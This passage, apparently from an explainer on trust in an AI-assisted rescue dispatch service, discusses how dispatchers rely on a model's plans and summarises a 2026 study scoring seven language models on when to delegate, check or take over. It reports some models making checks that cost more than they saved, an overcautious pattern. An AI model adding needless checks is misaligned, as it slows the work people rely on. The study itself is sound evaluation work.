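Their behaviour can look just as balanced. Suppose each dispatcher handles 50 calls, and the model's plan is good for 35 of them. The first dispatcher sends out every plan, including the 15 bad ones, and the second rejects every plan, including the 35 good ones. The team's acceptance rate is 50%, which looks cautious for a model that is right 70% of the time, but neither dispatcher is distinguishing good plans from bad. Testers should report each person's results and weight them by who makes the final decision, because if the first dispatcher approves every plan at night, her colleague's caution doesn't stop the bad ones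 on that shift.

Two careful people can also duplicate each other's work. If each checks the same 8 of a plan's 20 claims, 12 go unchecked. If they check different claims, 4 do, and if each picks 8 at random, the average is 7.2. The log should show how many claims at least one person checked, and whether either dispatcher skipped a claim because she assumed her colleague had checked it. Individual trust scores can't reveal this problem, because both people may trust the model the right amount but trust each other's checking too much.

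### Does the AI rely on people properly?

The model depends on the dispatchers too. It can accept their notes, request missing facts or question anything that looks wrong. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, tested how well language models make such choices in 324 scenarios, each with three consecutive decisions. In each one, a model reads the rules of a simulated task and the odds that a partner will do it well, then chooses whether to delegate, check, help or take over. Because the researchers specified all the probabilities and costs, they could calculate which action had the lowest expected cost over the remaining decisions.

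The table shows how often seven models chose that action. The last column covers 15 scenarios in which it is worth accepting a slightly higher cost at first to learn how reliable a partner is.

| Model | Best decision, average | All three decisions best | Chose to learn first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 12 of 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 12 of 15 |
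| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 9 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 1 of 15 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 0 of 15 |

In one of the 15, a model could follow one adviser's route or reserve two advisers' routes. Reserving both had a slightly lower expected cost at first (1.837 versus 1.860), but showed only whether at least one route had worked. Following one adviser showed whether that adviser was reliable, and reduced the expected cost of all three decisions from 9.282 to 8.681.

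Models also made checks that weren't worthwhile. In 32 scenarios of this kind, Claude Sonnet 5 checked 29 times and Gemini 3.8 Flash 26 times. In one of them, six of the seven models chose a test that cost 0.30 and would save them only 0.046. Other models made the opposite mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, skipped 8 of 42 checks that were worth making. Telling models the exact probability that each partner was reliable had limited benefit. With this information, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes on a subset of decisions but made three new ones.

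GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect score shows that current models can do the calculation when they know the rules, but they may not handle a real dispatcher as well, because nobody can tell them her exact error rate or how much harm an interruption would do. The test also used simulated partners and ran each model only once per scenario.

A rescue service could adapt the idea by giving its model notes with known gaps and mistakes, and recording which ones the model's questions address. Suppose asking about injuries takes one minute and changes the plan in 1 of 10 calls, saving 30 minutes each time. The question saves three minutes on average, which is more than the minute it takes, so it should be asked. The colour of the hiker's jacket might help a crew on the hillside, but if it can't change the plan, that question can wait until the crew has left.
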